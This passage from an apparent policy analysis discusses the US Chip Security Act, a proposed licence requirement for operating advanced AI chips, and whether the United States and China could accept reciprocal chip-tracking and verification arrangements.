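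The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another by October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Senators are considering adding three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act.

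On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. His support improves the bills' chances of being included in the defence bill, but the final text could still leave out the tracking requirement.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go beyond tracing advanced AI chips to controlling them. It would require a licence to operate the chips, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. If the requirement covered exported chips, Beijing would have a real example of the remote shutdown that it accused Nvidia of in 2025.

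### Whether Washington would accept the same terms

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act applies to chips abroad, so an Nvidia chip in Texas wouldn't need a security mechanism. Under equal terms, Chinese officials could check chips in Texas if Americans could check chips in Guizhou.

Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that. American AI companies would be telling a foreign rival where their computing power is, and some of the data centres involved do work for the US armed forces. The security objections would be much the same as China's. Trump has also said that he won't allow strong regulation of AI, and ChinaTechNews.com reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

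Exchanging declarations would be less intrusive, but the United States would first need to collect the information to declare. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report their largest computing clusters to the government. Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025. China is therefore closer to having a national count of AI chips than the United States is, so the United States would be the country holding up an exchange, contrary to the usual assumption.

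The United States also has a mixed record with third-party inspectors. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. If China wrote the same exceptions into an agreement on chips, American officials would probably call them loopholes, with some justification.

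Washington could accept the openly designed feature most easily, because each government would keep its own keys. It could start with exports, where the United States already wants tracing and China has few secrets to protect. If Telekom Malaysia ran Nvidia chips in one hall and Ascends in another, the Nvidia chips would respond to American servers and the Ascends to Chinese ones, using the same published design. Malaysian regulators could read both sets of replies, which would help make up for the customer records they lack.

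Neither country would have to open its own territory, and Beijing would have a system for tracking exported Ascend chips in case it ever wanted one. Beijing could also say that Chinese chips met the same standard as Nvidia's, which might help Huawei's sales more than it helped the government.

This arrangement would verify very little about China, since the chips that most worry Washington are already there. American officials might still reject it because a shared tracking standard would treat Ascend chips as legitimate products. Malaysia may not want two foreign governments querying the computers that hold its national data.
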